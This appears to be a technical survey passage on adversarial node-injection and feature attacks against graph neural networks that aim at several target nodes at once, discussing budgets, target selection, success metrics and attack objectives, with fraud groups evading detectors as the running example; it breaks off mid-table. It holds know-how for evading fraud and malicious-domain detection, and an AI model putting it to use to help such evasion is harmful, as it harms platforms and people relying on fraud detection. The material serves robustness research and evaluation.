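# Adversarial attacks on graph neural networks that target several nodes at once

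## Graph neural networks and attacks on several nodes at once

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join some of them, and each node usually has a list of numbers called its features. In a citation network, the nodes are documents, the edges are citations, and the features record which words occur in each document. In a social network, the nodes may be accounts and the edges friendships. A common task is node classification, in which the model learns from a few nodes whose classes are known and predicts the classes of the rest. Cora, a citation network widely used in this field, has 2,708 documents in seven classes. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained a graph neural network on 20 labelled Cora documents per class and tested it on 1,000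 others.

A node's prediction depends partly on its neighbours, so an attacker can change it by adding or altering something nearby, without touching the node itself. The same alteration also reaches other nearby nodes, which can both help and hinder an attacker who wants to change several predictions. Such an attacker has a target set, the nodes whose predictions they want to change, and needs one altered graph in which the network misclassifies as many of them as possible.

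### How neighbours enter a prediction

Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that many graph networks fit one scheme, message passing. Each node $v$ carries a vector $h_v$, which starts as its features. In every round the node collects a message from each neighbour, sums the messages, and updates its vector:

$$h_v^{\mathrm{new}}=U\Big(h_v,\ \sum_{u\in N(v)} M(h_v,h_u,e_{uv})\Big)$$

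Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and $e_{uv}$ holds any features of the edge between $u$ and $v$. $M$ computes a message and $U$ computes the update. Training adjusts both, and they may differ from round to round. For molecules, a last step pools all the vectors into one prediction for the whole graph. For node classification, the network instead predicts each node's class from its final vector.

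The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling is a simple member of this family and the usual victim in attack research. With two layers it is

$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\big),\qquad \hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\tilde D^{-1/2}$$

$X$ has one row of features per node. $A$ has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes, and adding the identity matrix $I$ links every node to itself. $\tilde D$ holds each node's degree (its number of edges) plus one for the self-link. In the first layer, $\hat A X$ replaces each node's features with a weighted mix of its own and its neighbours', the learned matrix $W^{(0)}$ recombines them, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The second layer mixes across edges again, $W^{(1)}$ turns the result into one score per class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

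Each layer carries information across one edge. A prediction from a two-layer GCN therefore depends only on nodes at most two hops away, and $k$ layers give a receptive field of $k$ hops. An attacker who wants to change a prediction has to alter the graph inside that field.

The effect of adding one neighbour depends on how many neighbours the node already has. Suppose each node has a single feature between 0 and 1, and a layer averages a node's value with those of its neighbours. If a node and its two neighbours all have value 1, adding a neighbour with value 0 lowers the average from 1 to 0.75. If the node had 19 neighbours at 1, the same addition would lower the average only to 20/21, or about 0.95. In general, adding a neighbour with value $x$ to a node with $d$ neighbours changes the node's average $\bar x$ by $(x-\bar x)/(d+2)$.

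The GCN multiplies the message from $w$ to $v$ by $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_v\tilde d_w}$, where $\tilde d$ is a node's degree plus one. Compared with the weight in a plain average, this weight falls more slowly as the receiver's degree grows, but it also falls as the sender's degree grows.

| Target's neighbours before the attack | Shift in plain average | GCN weight of the new node, if it has 1 edge | GCN weight, if it has 10 edges |
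|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

The last column matters most when there are many targets. A new node that the attacker connects to ten others sends each of them a message less than half as strong as it would send if it had only one neighbour.

Early experiments agree with the arithmetic about degree. On Cora, Zang, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks*, found that the nodes they managed to attack had an average degree of 4.29, compared with 7.08 for those they did not. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, reported a much smaller difference. After their attack, Nettack, the network still correctly classified 0.3% of targets with one to five neighbours and 5% of those with a hundred or more. But they allowed two more changes than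 the target had neighbours, so a well-connected node faced a much larger attack. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how such a node would fare under a fixed allowance, let alone one shared with other targets.

### What the attacker changes, when, and with what knowledge

The input to a graph neural network has two parts, the graph and the node features, and *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) classifies attacks by which part they change. A feature attack changes the feature values of existing nodes, which suits an attacker who owns some of them. For example, some detectors of malicious internet domains use digits and the "www" prefix in a domain's name as features. A domain's owner can rename it to add digits or drop the prefix, but cannot simply give it an ".edu" ending.

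Structure attacks change edges. Those that add or delete edges between existing nodes usually require control over other people's records. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Non-target-specific Node Injection Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, made the case for a cheaper route: breaching a platform's database is hard, while anyone can open fake accounts and send friend requests. An injection attack does only this. It adds injected nodes, with features and edges of the attacker's choice, and leaves the existing nodes and edges as they were. In matrix form,

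$$A'=\begin{bmatrix}A & B^\top\\ B & C\end{bmatrix},\qquad X'=\begin{bmatrix}X\\ X_{\mathrm{in}}\end{bmatrix}$$

where $B$ records edges between injected and existing nodes and $C$ edges among the injected nodes. Researchers differ on $C$. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Cluster Attack*, set it to zero because connected fake nodes are easier for a detector to locate, while Sun and colleagues allowed such edges. Although the block $A$ survives untouched, the normalised matrix $\hat A$ does not: every new edge raises the degree of the node it lands on, and the messages from that node's old neighbours lose weight.

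Attacks also differ in when they occur. An evasion attack acts on a trained network whose parameters stay fixed. A poisoning attack alters the data on which the network will train, so the attacker has to anticipate how the changes will affect training. The distinction is less clear for graphs than for images, because a GCN often trains on the same graph that contains the nodes it will later classify. Zügner and colleagues therefore tested both kinds of attack, and their direct attacks, which altered the target node itself, succeeded on almost every target even after retraining.

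Attackers differ in how much they know about the network. A white-box attacker has its parameters and can compute gradients, which give the direction in which each small change moves a prediction. An attacker without the parameters can train a surrogate model, attack that, and hope the same changes work on the real network. Alternatively, the attacker can query the real network with altered graphs and use the answers to choose the next change. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) points out that a gradient attack is white-box if it computes gradients through the network under attack, but a transfer attack if it computes them through a surrogate.

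Papers use "black-box" for attackers with different knowledge and access, so a claim of black-box robustness is unclear unless it specifies the attacker. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2025) applies the term to an attacker who has the original graph, some labels and a surrogate model. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) uses "gray-box" for an attacker who has the training data and labels and can train a surrogate. In *JANUS* (2025), the black-box attacker usually has only query feedback. Wang and colleagues limited the number of queries and let the attacker observe only the neighbourhood of the targets. The attack in *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) uses queries and no surrogate. In *Multi-Instance Adversarial Attack on GNN-Based Malicious Domain Detection* (2023),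 Nazzal, Khalil and colleagues used queries to label the data on which they trained a surrogate.

### One altered graph for every target

Suppose a group runs twelve accounts that post paid reviews. The platform's network classifies accounts as fraudulent or benign, and has flagged all twelve. The group can open a few new accounts and choose what they do and whom they connect to. It gains little if one arrangement of new accounts would clear the first account and a quite different arrangement would clear the second, because the platform works from one graph. Choi and colleagues study groups of this kind in spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud, and state the problem as

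$$\min_{G'}\ \sum_{t\in T}\mathbb 1\big[\hat y_t(G')=y_t\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad |V_{\mathrm{in}}|\le\Delta,\ \ |E_{\mathrm{in}}|\le\eta$$

Here $T$ is the target set, $y_t$ is the true class of target $t$, and $\hat y_t(G')$ is the network's prediction for $t$ in the altered graph $G'$. The sum counts the targets that the network still classifies correctly. The budget consists of $\Delta$, the limit on injected nodes, and $\eta$, the limit on injected edges. Every term uses the same $G'$, and all the targets share this budget.

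An altered graph that misleads the network on several nodes at once also misleads it on each of them individually. The number of nodes an attacker can mislead the network on one at a time, within some budget, is therefore an upper bound on the number possible at once within that budget. The attacker may not be able to reach that bound. In *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021) misled the network on 100%, 98.60% and 94.98% of nodes in three datasets, using one injected node and one edge per attack. Each attack targeted one node and produced its own altered graph, so these percentages don't measure how many nodes a single altered graph can affect at once.

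Sharing can help the attacker. In an example Tao and colleagues took from the social network Reddit, a single injected node with a single edge made the graph neural network misclassify nine nodes. The fraud group is well suited to this kind of attack because all its accounts need to be reclassified from fraudulent to benign, so a misleading neighbour that helps one account will often help another.

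Targets of different classes are harder to mislead with the same injected node. Suppose a feature ranges from −1 to 1, and a one-layer network averages it over a node and its neighbours, predicting class A if the average is positive and B if it is negative. Two targets, each with two neighbours, have averages of 0.2 and −0.2, so the network correctly classifies the first as A and the second as B. The attacker connects one injected node with value −1 to both. The first target's average becomes (3 × 0.2 − 1)/4 = −0.1, which flips its prediction, but the second's becomes −0.4, which is further from flipping than before. A value of +1 does the reverse, and no value flips both. This is interference, where a change that helps mislead the network on one target makes it harder to mislead on another. The attacker could inject a second node and give each target its own, but in a two-layer network this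 separates them only if neither injected node is within two hops of the other target.

For feature changes, a simplified network shows where the conflict comes from. Zügner and colleagues used a surrogate that drops the ReLU, so that the class scores are just $\hat A^2XW$, with the two weight matrices merged into one. Raising feature $i$ of node $u$ by one unit then changes target $t$'s score for a wrong class $c$, relative to its correct class $y$, by

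$$[\hat A^2]_{tu}\,(W_{ic}-W_{iy})$$

The first factor is never negative and depends only on the graph, and the second depends only on the two classes. So in this linear model, when two targets have the same correct class and the same desired wrong class, a feature change can affect them by different amounts but never in opposite directions.

Nazzal and colleagues took 100 malicious domains belonging to one simulated attacker and applied an existing single-target attack to them one after another. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on a single domain, but the overall success rate fell substantially as the number of attacked domains grew. This happened even though the constraints on the attack stayed the same and every domain was meant to move from malicious to benign. Feature changes cannot conflict in this way in the linear model, so the drop presumably comes from things that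 model leaves out, such as the nonlinear parts of the network or the effect of changed edges on every node's weights.

### Other attacks that the same words describe

The literature has no settled term for an attack on a set of target nodes. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) follows a common division between targeted attacks, which aim at a single node, and global attacks, which aim to reduce performance over all nodes. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* instead calls an attack targeted when it aims at a chosen subset of the test nodes. A study can also have many targets without attacking them jointly. Zügner and colleagues, for example, selected 40 target nodes for each split of the data but computed a separate attack for each one.

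Global attacks use one altered graph for many nodes. *GANI* (Fang, Wen and colleagues, 2022), for example, injects nodes to lower a retrained network's accuracy over the whole test set. Such an attack does not select which nodes are misclassified. It could lower a fraud detector's accuracy by ten points and still leave all twelve review accounts flagged. An operator is also likely to notice a general loss of accuracy.

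Universal attacks are easier to confuse with joint ones because they reuse one perturbation across many targets. Zang and colleagues searched for a few existing "anchor" nodes whose links to any chosen node could be flipped (existing links deleted, missing ones created) to change that node's prediction. On Cora, six anchors were enough for a success rate above 80%. The same anchors are used for every target, but the altered graph differs each time because only the current target's links are flipped. Zang, Chen and Yuan (2023), in *GUAP*, did the same with a patch of injected nodes and trained it to leave all predictions except the current target's unchanged, which is close to the opposite of what a fraud group needs. Anchors may also fail on some targets when the target set mixes classes. They mostly belonged to one class and pulled targets into it, so in one Cora experiment the attack succeeded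 on 96.5% of nodes from other classes and on none from the anchors' own.

Finally, in work on backdoors, "multi-target" refers to output labels. A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted by poisoning the training data, that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. In *BadImplant*, Khan, Miah and Bi (2026) plant several triggers in one model, each tied to its own label, and call this a multi-targeted attack. Their model classifies whole graphs, so the attack has no target nodes, and the interference they aim to avoid is between triggers.

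## Setting up the test: targets, access, budget and measure of success

Before running an attack, a tester has to decide which nodes to target, what the attacker knows, how much the attacker may add or change, and what counts as success. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* reports over 453,000 experiments with single-target attacks and concludes that the choice of targets and the training of the attacked network can completely distort measurements of an attack's strength. With several targets, the tester also has to decide which nodes to group together and how to count a partial success.

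### Choosing the targets

The simplest way to choose targets is to pick nodes at random. Wang and colleagues tested Cluster Attack this way, with a new target set for each of 100 runs. On a sparse graph such as Cora, random nodes usually lie far apart and often belong to different classes. A random set therefore tests whether one injected node can work against dissimilar targets. It gives little evidence about targets that influence one another's predictions, as the accounts in a fraud group may.

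To test G-NIA, their trained injection attack, Tao and colleagues chose targets that were closer together, in non-overlapping groups of three nodes at most two hops apart. A single injected node can then reach all three nodes in a group with few edges.

Choi and colleagues tested their attack, MonTi, on groups taken from real records. In GossipCop-S, a graph of news articles, a target set consists of fake articles that the same user tweeted. In YelpChi, a graph of reviews, it consists of fake reviews by one user, or of one product within one month. These sets resemble actual fraud groups more closely, but they can overlap. GossipCop-S has 2,438 target sets, averaging 8 to 12 articles each, but only 3,898 fake articles, so the average fake article belongs to at least five sets. An article that is easy to attack therefore raises the success rate of several sets, and the test provides less independent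 evidence than the number of sets suggests.

To test MintA, an attack on detectors of malicious domains, Nazzal and colleagues needed 100 connected domains belonging to one attacker. They couldn't get data on a real attacker's domains, so they tried two substitutes. First they registered their own domains, which put them under the same practical constraints as an attacker. But these domains hosted nothing harmful, and the detector flagged only 29.6% of them before the attack. They then sampled connected domains from those labeled malicious, and the detector flagged 93.3% of these before the attack. This difference in initial detection rates affects how to read the two experiments' success rates.

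A target set can also be a whole class. In *Node Injection for Class-specific Network Poisoning*, Sharma, Kukreja and colleagues (2023) inject nodes to make the model misclassify one class as another, which they call the base class. This is a poisoning attack, so the injected nodes enter the training data, labeled as the base class. A fraud group usually has a narrower goal, since it gains little from clearing other people's accounts. The result depends heavily on which two classes the tester picks. On Cora, with the same budget, the attack cut accuracy on one target class from 81.8% to 50.7%, but on another only from 82.1% to 80.5%.

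However the targets are grouped, some nodes are easier to attack than others. Many studies choose targets as Zügner and colleagues did: ten correctly classified nodes with the highest margin (the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other), ten with the lowest, and twenty at random. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* argues that this may pick too few high-degree nodes (those with many neighbours), which are harder to attack. Its tests add the ten nodes with the highest degree and the ten with the lowest, and take only ten at random. A tester who uses real groups can't choose each member this way, but can report the members' degrees and margins and break down the results accordingly.

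### Deciding what the attacker knows

A surrogate model may be very similar to the network under attack or quite different from it. In one set of experiments, Choi and colleagues used a surrogate with the same architecture as the victim, and the two differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. In a harder test, they used a GCN as the surrogate for specialised fraud detectors. A real attacker may also lack the victim's training data. In *Navigating the Black Box*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that two injection attacks succeeded much less often when the surrogate and the victim were trained on different data. They propose a stricter rule for black-box tests: the attacker gets labels for only a few nodes, none of them targets or training nodes of the victim.

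If the attacker can query the network, both the number of queries and what each one involves matter. On Cora, Wang and colleagues allowed one query per feature for each target and each injected node. With 1,433 features, ten targets and four injected nodes, that is 14 × 1,433 = 20,062 queries, although they report that the attack still worked well with 40% of them. The queries return class scores, and many of them try out a new change to an injected node's features, so an operator would have many chances to notice the attack. Nazzal and colleagues needed only 600 queries, all to label the surrogate's training data. Both are black-box attacks with limited queries, but the first needs far more access.

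### Setting the budget

The budgets in these studies differ even more. In the table, $\bar d$ is the average degree in the graph, and $m$ is the number of nodes the injected node may connect to (the targets and their direct neighbours).

| Study | Injected nodes | Limit on injected edges | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | 1 | The smaller of (targets × $\bar d$) and $m/2$ | 3 targets on Reddit: at most 11 edges |
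| Wang and colleagues | 4 | 1 per target | 10 targets: 10 edges |
| Sharma and colleagues | 3–15% of the size of the target class | Injected nodes × $\bar d$ | 400 targets on Cora, 7%: 28 nodes, 137 edges |
| Choi and colleagues | Depends on the targets' neighbourhood | Depends on the targets' degrees | 5 targets on YelpChi: 20 nodes, 1,680 edges |

The last row needs some explanation. Choi and colleagues reason that a group's connections reflect its resources, so a better-connected group should get a larger budget. The members often share neighbours, though, and adding up their degrees would count those neighbours several times. They therefore use $B$, the number of distinct nodes among the targets and their direct neighbours:

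$$\Delta=\max\big(\lfloor \rho\,\min(B,\bar B)+0.5\rfloor,\,1\big)$$

$$\eta=\Delta\cdot\max\big(\lfloor \min(d_T,\ \xi\,\bar d)+0.5\rfloor,\,1\big)$$

As before, $\Delta$ and $\eta$ limit the injected nodes and edges. $\bar B$ is the average of $B$ over all target sets, and $d_T$ is the average degree of the targets. The brackets with the added 0.5 round to the nearest whole number. The parameters $\rho$ and $\xi$ control the size of the budget, and the two minimums cap it.

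For YelpChi, $\rho=0.05$ and $\xi=0.5$. The graph has 45,900 nodes and 3,846,910 edges, so its average degree is 2 × 3,846,910 / 45,900, or about 168. Suppose five fake reviews have an average degree of 120 and, with their neighbours, make up 400 distinct nodes, which is below the average for a target set. The node budget is 0.05 × 400 = 20. Half the graph's average degree is about 84, which is less than the targets' average of 120, so the attacker gets 84 edges per injected node, or 20 × 84 = 1,680 in all.

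These numbers are typical. On YelpChi, the budgets average 25 injected nodes and 2,120 edges for target sets that average fewer than five reviews, or roughly five injected nodes and over 400 edges per target. Wang and colleagues allow one edge per target. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because one edge matters much less in YelpChi, where the average node has 168, than in Cora, where it has fewer than five. Even so, a network that withstands the smaller attack may well fail against the larger one.

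A fixed number of injected nodes can also change the nature of the test as the target set grows. With four injected nodes, Wang and colleagues' attacker can give each of three targets its own injected node, but if there are ten targets, some have to share. The attack's success rate on Cora fell from 99% with three targets to 72% with ten, and this sharing is a likely reason.

When the budget grows with the group, the effect of group size can't be separated from the effect of the budget. Choi and colleagues found that MonTi worked much better for large groups on GossipCop-S, but their formula gave each of the smallest groups one injected node and each of the largest at least 50. Against CARE-GNN, a detector built for fraud graphs, MonTi raised the misclassification rate from 48.0% to 58.7% when $B$ was at most 10, and from 55.0% to 98.7% when $B$ was over 1,000. Choi and colleagues conclude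 that large gangs are a particular threat to these detectors, but the larger budgets could also explain the difference.

Limits on features can also affect the success rate. Tao and colleagues achieved 94.98% with single targets on Citeseer, a citation network, when the injected node could have as many non-zero features as the existing node with the most. The rate fell to 86.97% when the limit was the average number. Nazzal and colleagues' feature budget has no effect, because it is large enough to move every editable feature across its full range on every attacked domain. The real constraint on their attacker is that only five of the detector's 21 domain features are editable.

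The tester should also say where new edges may go. Lyu and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, in which an injected node connects to the target, from indirect attacks, in which it may connect only to other nodes nearby. An indirect attack is more realistic if the target can refuse connections.

No single budget is right, so it is best to test several. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* reports that misclassification rises steadily with the number of injected nodes or edges and then levels off. Choi and colleagues saw a similar curve for MonTi. Testing only at budgets where the curve is flat does not show which attacks are more efficient or whether the network can withstand smaller ones.

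### Averages and whole groups

Most studies report the average share of targets that the network misclassifies. G-NIA's average on Reddit was 92.62% for groups of three targets. We can't tell from this average how often the attack succeeded on all three targets in a group.

Let $a$ be the average and $p$ the share of groups in which the network misclassifies every target. For a given $a$, $p$ is highest if the attack fails completely in all the other groups, in which case $p=a$, or 92.6%. It is lowest if the attack misses just one target in each of the other groups. Then

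$$a=p+\tfrac{2}{3}(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=3a-2=0.779$$

The true figure could lie anywhere from 77.9% to 92.6%. In general, for groups of $n$ targets,

$$\max\big(0,\ 1-n(1-a)\big)\ \le\ p\ \le\ a$$

and the range widens quickly as groups grow. For twelve accounts, like the review group in the previous section, the same average would allow any value from 11% to 93%. For lower averages, even groups of three leave almost everything open. On Citeseer, G-NIA's average was 63.51%, which is possible even if it never succeeded on a whole group.

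The better measure depends on the attacker. A group that sells reviews benefits from each account it gets past the classifier, so the average is a reasonable measure of its success. But if investigators can trace the whole group from one flagged account, the attack is of little use unless it works on every account. A tester can cover both cases by reporting how many groups had no misclassified targets, how many had one, how many had two, and so on.

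When groups differ in size, the average also depends on how the tester weights them. Suppose the attack succeeds on all 80 targets in one group and fails on both targets in each of ten other groups. The average is 80% if every target counts equally and 9% if every group does. Choi and colleagues weight groups by size, so their averages mostly describe the larger groups, which also tend to get larger budgets.

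Studies even differ on what counts as success for a single target. On Cora and Citeseer, Wang and colleagues require the network to predict a particular wrong class. On two larger graphs, they count any change in the prediction, which is easier to achieve. As they word it, this would include a change from a wrong class to the right one.

### The rate before the attack

A high misclassification rate after an attack can mean little if the rate was already high. On YelpChi, the GCN misclassified 87.14% of the fraud targets before any attack. MonTi raised this to 92.23%, an increase of about five percentage points. TDGIA, an earlier injection attack, lowered it to 86.87%, so on balance it slightly helped the detector, although the final figure alone could be mistaken for an 87% success rate.

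The GCN was a poor detector even before the attack. Its AUC, the probability that it gives a random fraudulent node a higher fraud score than a random benign one, was 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing. On LifeIns, a graph of insurance claims, the GCN detected fraud much better, and MonTi raised the misclassification rate from 27.72% to 99.47%. The LifeIns result is much stronger evidence that the attack works, even though the final rates on the two graphs are only seven points apart.

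One remedy is to target only nodes that the network classifies correctly before the attack, as *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* does. This suits real groups less well because it leaves out members that the detector has missed, and an attack can expose them. It is better to keep the whole group and count both the members that the attack hides and those it exposes.

Nazzal and colleagues do this. Alongside the success rate, they report a negative flip rate: the share of the attacker's previously undetected domains that the detector flags after the attack. With feature changes, MintA had similar success rates on the domains they created and those they sampled, but its overall benefit was very different:

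| For 100 domains, on average | Created | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected before the attack | 70.4 | 6.7 |
| Flagged before, undetected after | 23.7 (80% of those flagged) | 71.8 (77%) |
| Undetected before, flagged after | 9.2 (13% of those undetected) | 1.3 (20%) |
| Net gain for the attacker | 14.5 | 70.5 |

When they instead changed the IP addresses that the created domains pointed to, 53% of the flagged domains escaped detection, but the net gain was only five domains.

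A success rate also needs a stated denominator. Nazzal and colleagues divide the number of successes by the number of domains attacked so far in one experiment, and by all 100 domains in another. If an attacker has attacked ten domains and succeeded on eight, the first method gives 80% and the second 8%.

An attack should also do clearly better than injecting nodes at random within the same budget before anyone credits its method. In Tao and colleagues' tests on groups of three in Citeseer, random injection lowered the misclassification rate from 19.70% to 16.49%. On ogbn-products, a graph of products that customers buy together, it raised the rate from 16.28% to 21.69%.

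### Harm to other nodes

An attack can also change predictions for nodes outside the target set. These changes may matter to the people affected, and they make the attack easier to notice. After MintA changed features on all 100 domains, the detector cleared about 29 previously flagged neighbouring domains that did not belong to the attacker. It also newly flagged about seven benign ones.

Choi and colleagues found almost no effect on non-target nodes. With CARE-GNN on GossipCop-S, for example, the misclassification rate for these nodes in the test set went from 18.72% to 18.65%. But this is an average over the whole test set, most of which is far from the injected nodes. YelpChi's test set has about 18,000 nodes, so 50 wrongly flagged neighbours would change its rate by less than 0.3 percentage points. A separate count for nodes within two hops of the targets or the injected nodes would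 be more informative.

Some attacks try to avoid harming non-target nodes, usually with a trade-off. Wang and colleagues can add a term to their objective that protects the targets' direct neighbours, but they switch it off in their main comparisons. The success rates from those comparisons therefore measure the attack without this protection, and shouldn't be reported alongside a claim that the attack leaves non-target nodes alone.

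### What a report should state

Other people can compare a result with their own only if the report gives:

- how the tester chose the target sets, how many there were, and whether they overlapped, with the sizes of the sets and the classes, degrees and margins of their members
- the network's architecture and tuning, its accuracy on the unaltered graph, and whether it retrained after the attack
- which parts of the graph, features and labels the attacker could see, what data the surrogate learned from, and how many queries the attacker made and what they returned
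- the limits on injected nodes, edges and features, the average numbers actually used per target set, and where new edges could go, with results for several budgets
- whether success meant any wrong class or a particular one, and what the denominator was
- the misclassification rate before the attack, after it, and after random injection with the same budget, with the number of targets that changed in each direction
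- the share of target sets in which the attack succeeded on every member, next to the average and its weighting
- changes in the predictions for nearby nodes outside the target set
- how much the results varied across random splits of the data and repeated training runs.

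## Writing one objective for many targets

An attacker searching for a good altered graph needs a single number to rank candidate graphs. For one target, the target's margin is enough. For several targets, the attacker has to combine their margins into a set-level objective, and how it combines them determines which targets get most of the budget. A tester who uses a poor objective can easily conclude that a network is robust when the attack was just weak.

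### Why the count is hard to optimise

Let $m_t$ be target $t$'s margin in the altered graph. The attacker wants to minimise the number of targets with $m_t>0$, which are the ones the network still classifies correctly. Suppose three targets have margins of 0.4, and a change to an injected node lowers all three to 0.1. The attacker is now much closer to success, but the count is still three. The count changes only when a margin crosses zero, so its gradient is zero everywhere else and can't guide the attacker's next change.

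Attackers who use queries instead of gradients have much the same problem. *Query-based Adversarial Attacks on Graph with Fake Nodes* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the Cluster Attack paper, describes an attack that switches one feature of an injected node at a time and keeps the change if the objective falls. A single feature rarely changes a prediction, so if the objective were the count, almost every query would return the same value as the one before.

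Attackers therefore replace the count with something that changes gradually. Most substitutes apply some function $\varphi$ to each margin and add up the results:

$$L=\sum_{t\in T}\varphi(m_t),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}=\sum_{t\in T}\varphi'(m_t)\,\frac{\partial m_t}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is anything the attacker can adjust, such as a feature value of an injected node. The factor $\partial m_t/\partial x$ is the effect of $x$ on a target's margin, and $\varphi'(m_t)$ is the objective's weight on that target. These weights determine whether the attacker makes a change that causes interference.

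### The usual substitutes

Networks usually minimise cross-entropy in training. For one node $t$, this loss is $-\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. An attacker can maximise the total loss over the target nodes by minimising $\sum_t \log p_t$.

Tao and colleagues train G-NIA to minimise the plain sum of the margins, $\sum_t m_t$. Choi and colleagues clip each margin at zero and minimise the average of $\max(m_t,0)$, so a target stops contributing once the surrogate misclassifies it. Wang and colleagues also clip at zero, but they measure how far the target is from a particular wrong label $c$:

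$$\ell_t=\max\Big(\max_{j\ne c} f_{t,j}-f_{t,c},\ 0\Big)$$

where $f_{t,j}$ is the network's output for class $j$. This reaches zero only when the network gives class $c$ the top score. With two classes it is the same as clipping the ordinary margin. In practice they take the square root of each target's term, which puts more weight on targets that are close to flipping.

*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) proposed $\sum_t\tanh(m_t)$, where tanh is steep around zero and flattens towards −1 and 1. An attacker who needs to mislead the network on every target can instead minimise the largest margin, $\max_t m_t$.

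The table gives the weight each objective puts on four targets in the same set, two already misclassified and two still classified correctly. The cross-entropy row assumes two classes, in which case the weight is $1-p_t$.

| Objective | Margin −3 | Margin −0.1 | Margin 0.4 | Margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed cross-entropy | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Summed margins | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clipped margins | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
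| Square root of clipped margins | 0 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| tanh of the margins | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| Worst margin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a feature change would lower the first target's margin from −3 to −3.3 and raise the third's from 0.4 to 0.6. The plain sum falls by 0.1, so an attacker using it would make the change, even though the first target is already misclassified and the third would become harder to flip. The clipped sum rises by 0.2 and the tanh sum by about 0.15, so an attacker using either would reject the change.

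### Two comparisons

These differences can make an attacker choose the wrong graph. In the table below, the attacker compares two possible outcomes for three targets, and then another two. Lower values are better for the attacker.

| Objective | (−6, 0.5, 0.5): flips 1 | (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1): flips 3 | (0.4, 0.4, 0.4): flips 0 | (−0.1, −0.1, 1.5): flips 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed cross-entropy | −6.95 | −2.23 | −1.54 | −1.69 |
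| Summed margins | −5.0 | −0.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Clipped margins | 1.0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Square root of clipped margins | 1.41 | 0 | 1.90 | 1.22 |
| tanh of the margins | −0.08 | −0.30 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| Worst margin | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

In the first pair, the plain sum is lower when one target flips than when all three do, because a single very negative margin outweighs the other margins. Cross-entropy has the same problem. Clipping the margins fixes it, because a margin of −6 then counts no more than a margin of −0.1.

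Clipping ranks the second pair of outcomes incorrectly. It still counts every unit of a positive margin equally, so the one unflipped target, with a margin of 1.5, outweighs the two that flipped, and the attacker chooses the outcome that flips none. Tanh ranks the pair correctly because it limits that target's contribution to at most 1. Wang and colleagues' square root also ranks the pair correctly.

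The plain sum is less of a problem for G-NIA than with these numbers. Tao and colleagues define the network's outputs as probabilities, so no margin can go below −1. But margins of (−0.9, 0.2, 0.2) add up to −0.5, which is still a better score than the −0.3 from three margins of −0.1.

The tanh sum can also rank outcomes differently from the count. The outcome (−2, 0.1, 0.1) flips one target and has a tanh sum of −0.76, so an attacker minimizing the sum would prefer it to (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1), which flips all three but has a sum of −0.30. A steeper function such as $\tanh(10m)$ ranks these two outcomes correctly. However, the count has no useful gradient, and functions that approximate it more closely share more of this problem. The slope of $\tanh(10m)$ at a margin of 1.5 is about $4\times10^{-12}$, so a target that far from flipping would have practically no influence on the search.

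### How much the choice matters in practice

Geisler and colleagues tested these objectives in 2021 in attacks on whole graphs. They added and deleted edges between existing nodes to lower a trained network's accuracy, with one budget for all the nodes. (The same paper introduced a way to do this on large graphs without storing every possible edge.)

"Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale" argues that an objective should have two properties. It should ignore nodes that the network already misclassifies, and it should put the most weight on the correctly classified nodes that are closest to being misclassified. Cross-entropy lacks the first property and clipped margins lack the second. The paper's masked cross-entropy, which averages only over correctly classified nodes, has both when there are two classes.

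They also prove that a greedy attack guided by such an objective flips as many nodes as possible, assuming that the nodes' receptive fields don't overlap and that the budget needed to flip a node depends only on its margin and rises with it. The proof is that if a plan flips one node but not another that needs less budget, the attacker can swap them and flip just as many nodes without using more budget. The first assumption is doubtful for a fraud group, because members often share neighbours. One injected node might flip four members with large margins using less budget than it takes to flip two isolated members with small ones.

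A GCN tested on Cora ML, a version of the Cora citation network, had an accuracy of 82.7% before the attack. The greedy attack flips the edges with the largest gradients. Projected gradient descent instead gives every possible edge change a weight between 0 and 1, adjusts all the weights at each step, and samples the actual changes at the end.

| Objective | Greedy, 1% of edges | Greedy, 10% | Projected gradient, 1% | Projected gradient, 10% |
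|---|---|---|---|---|
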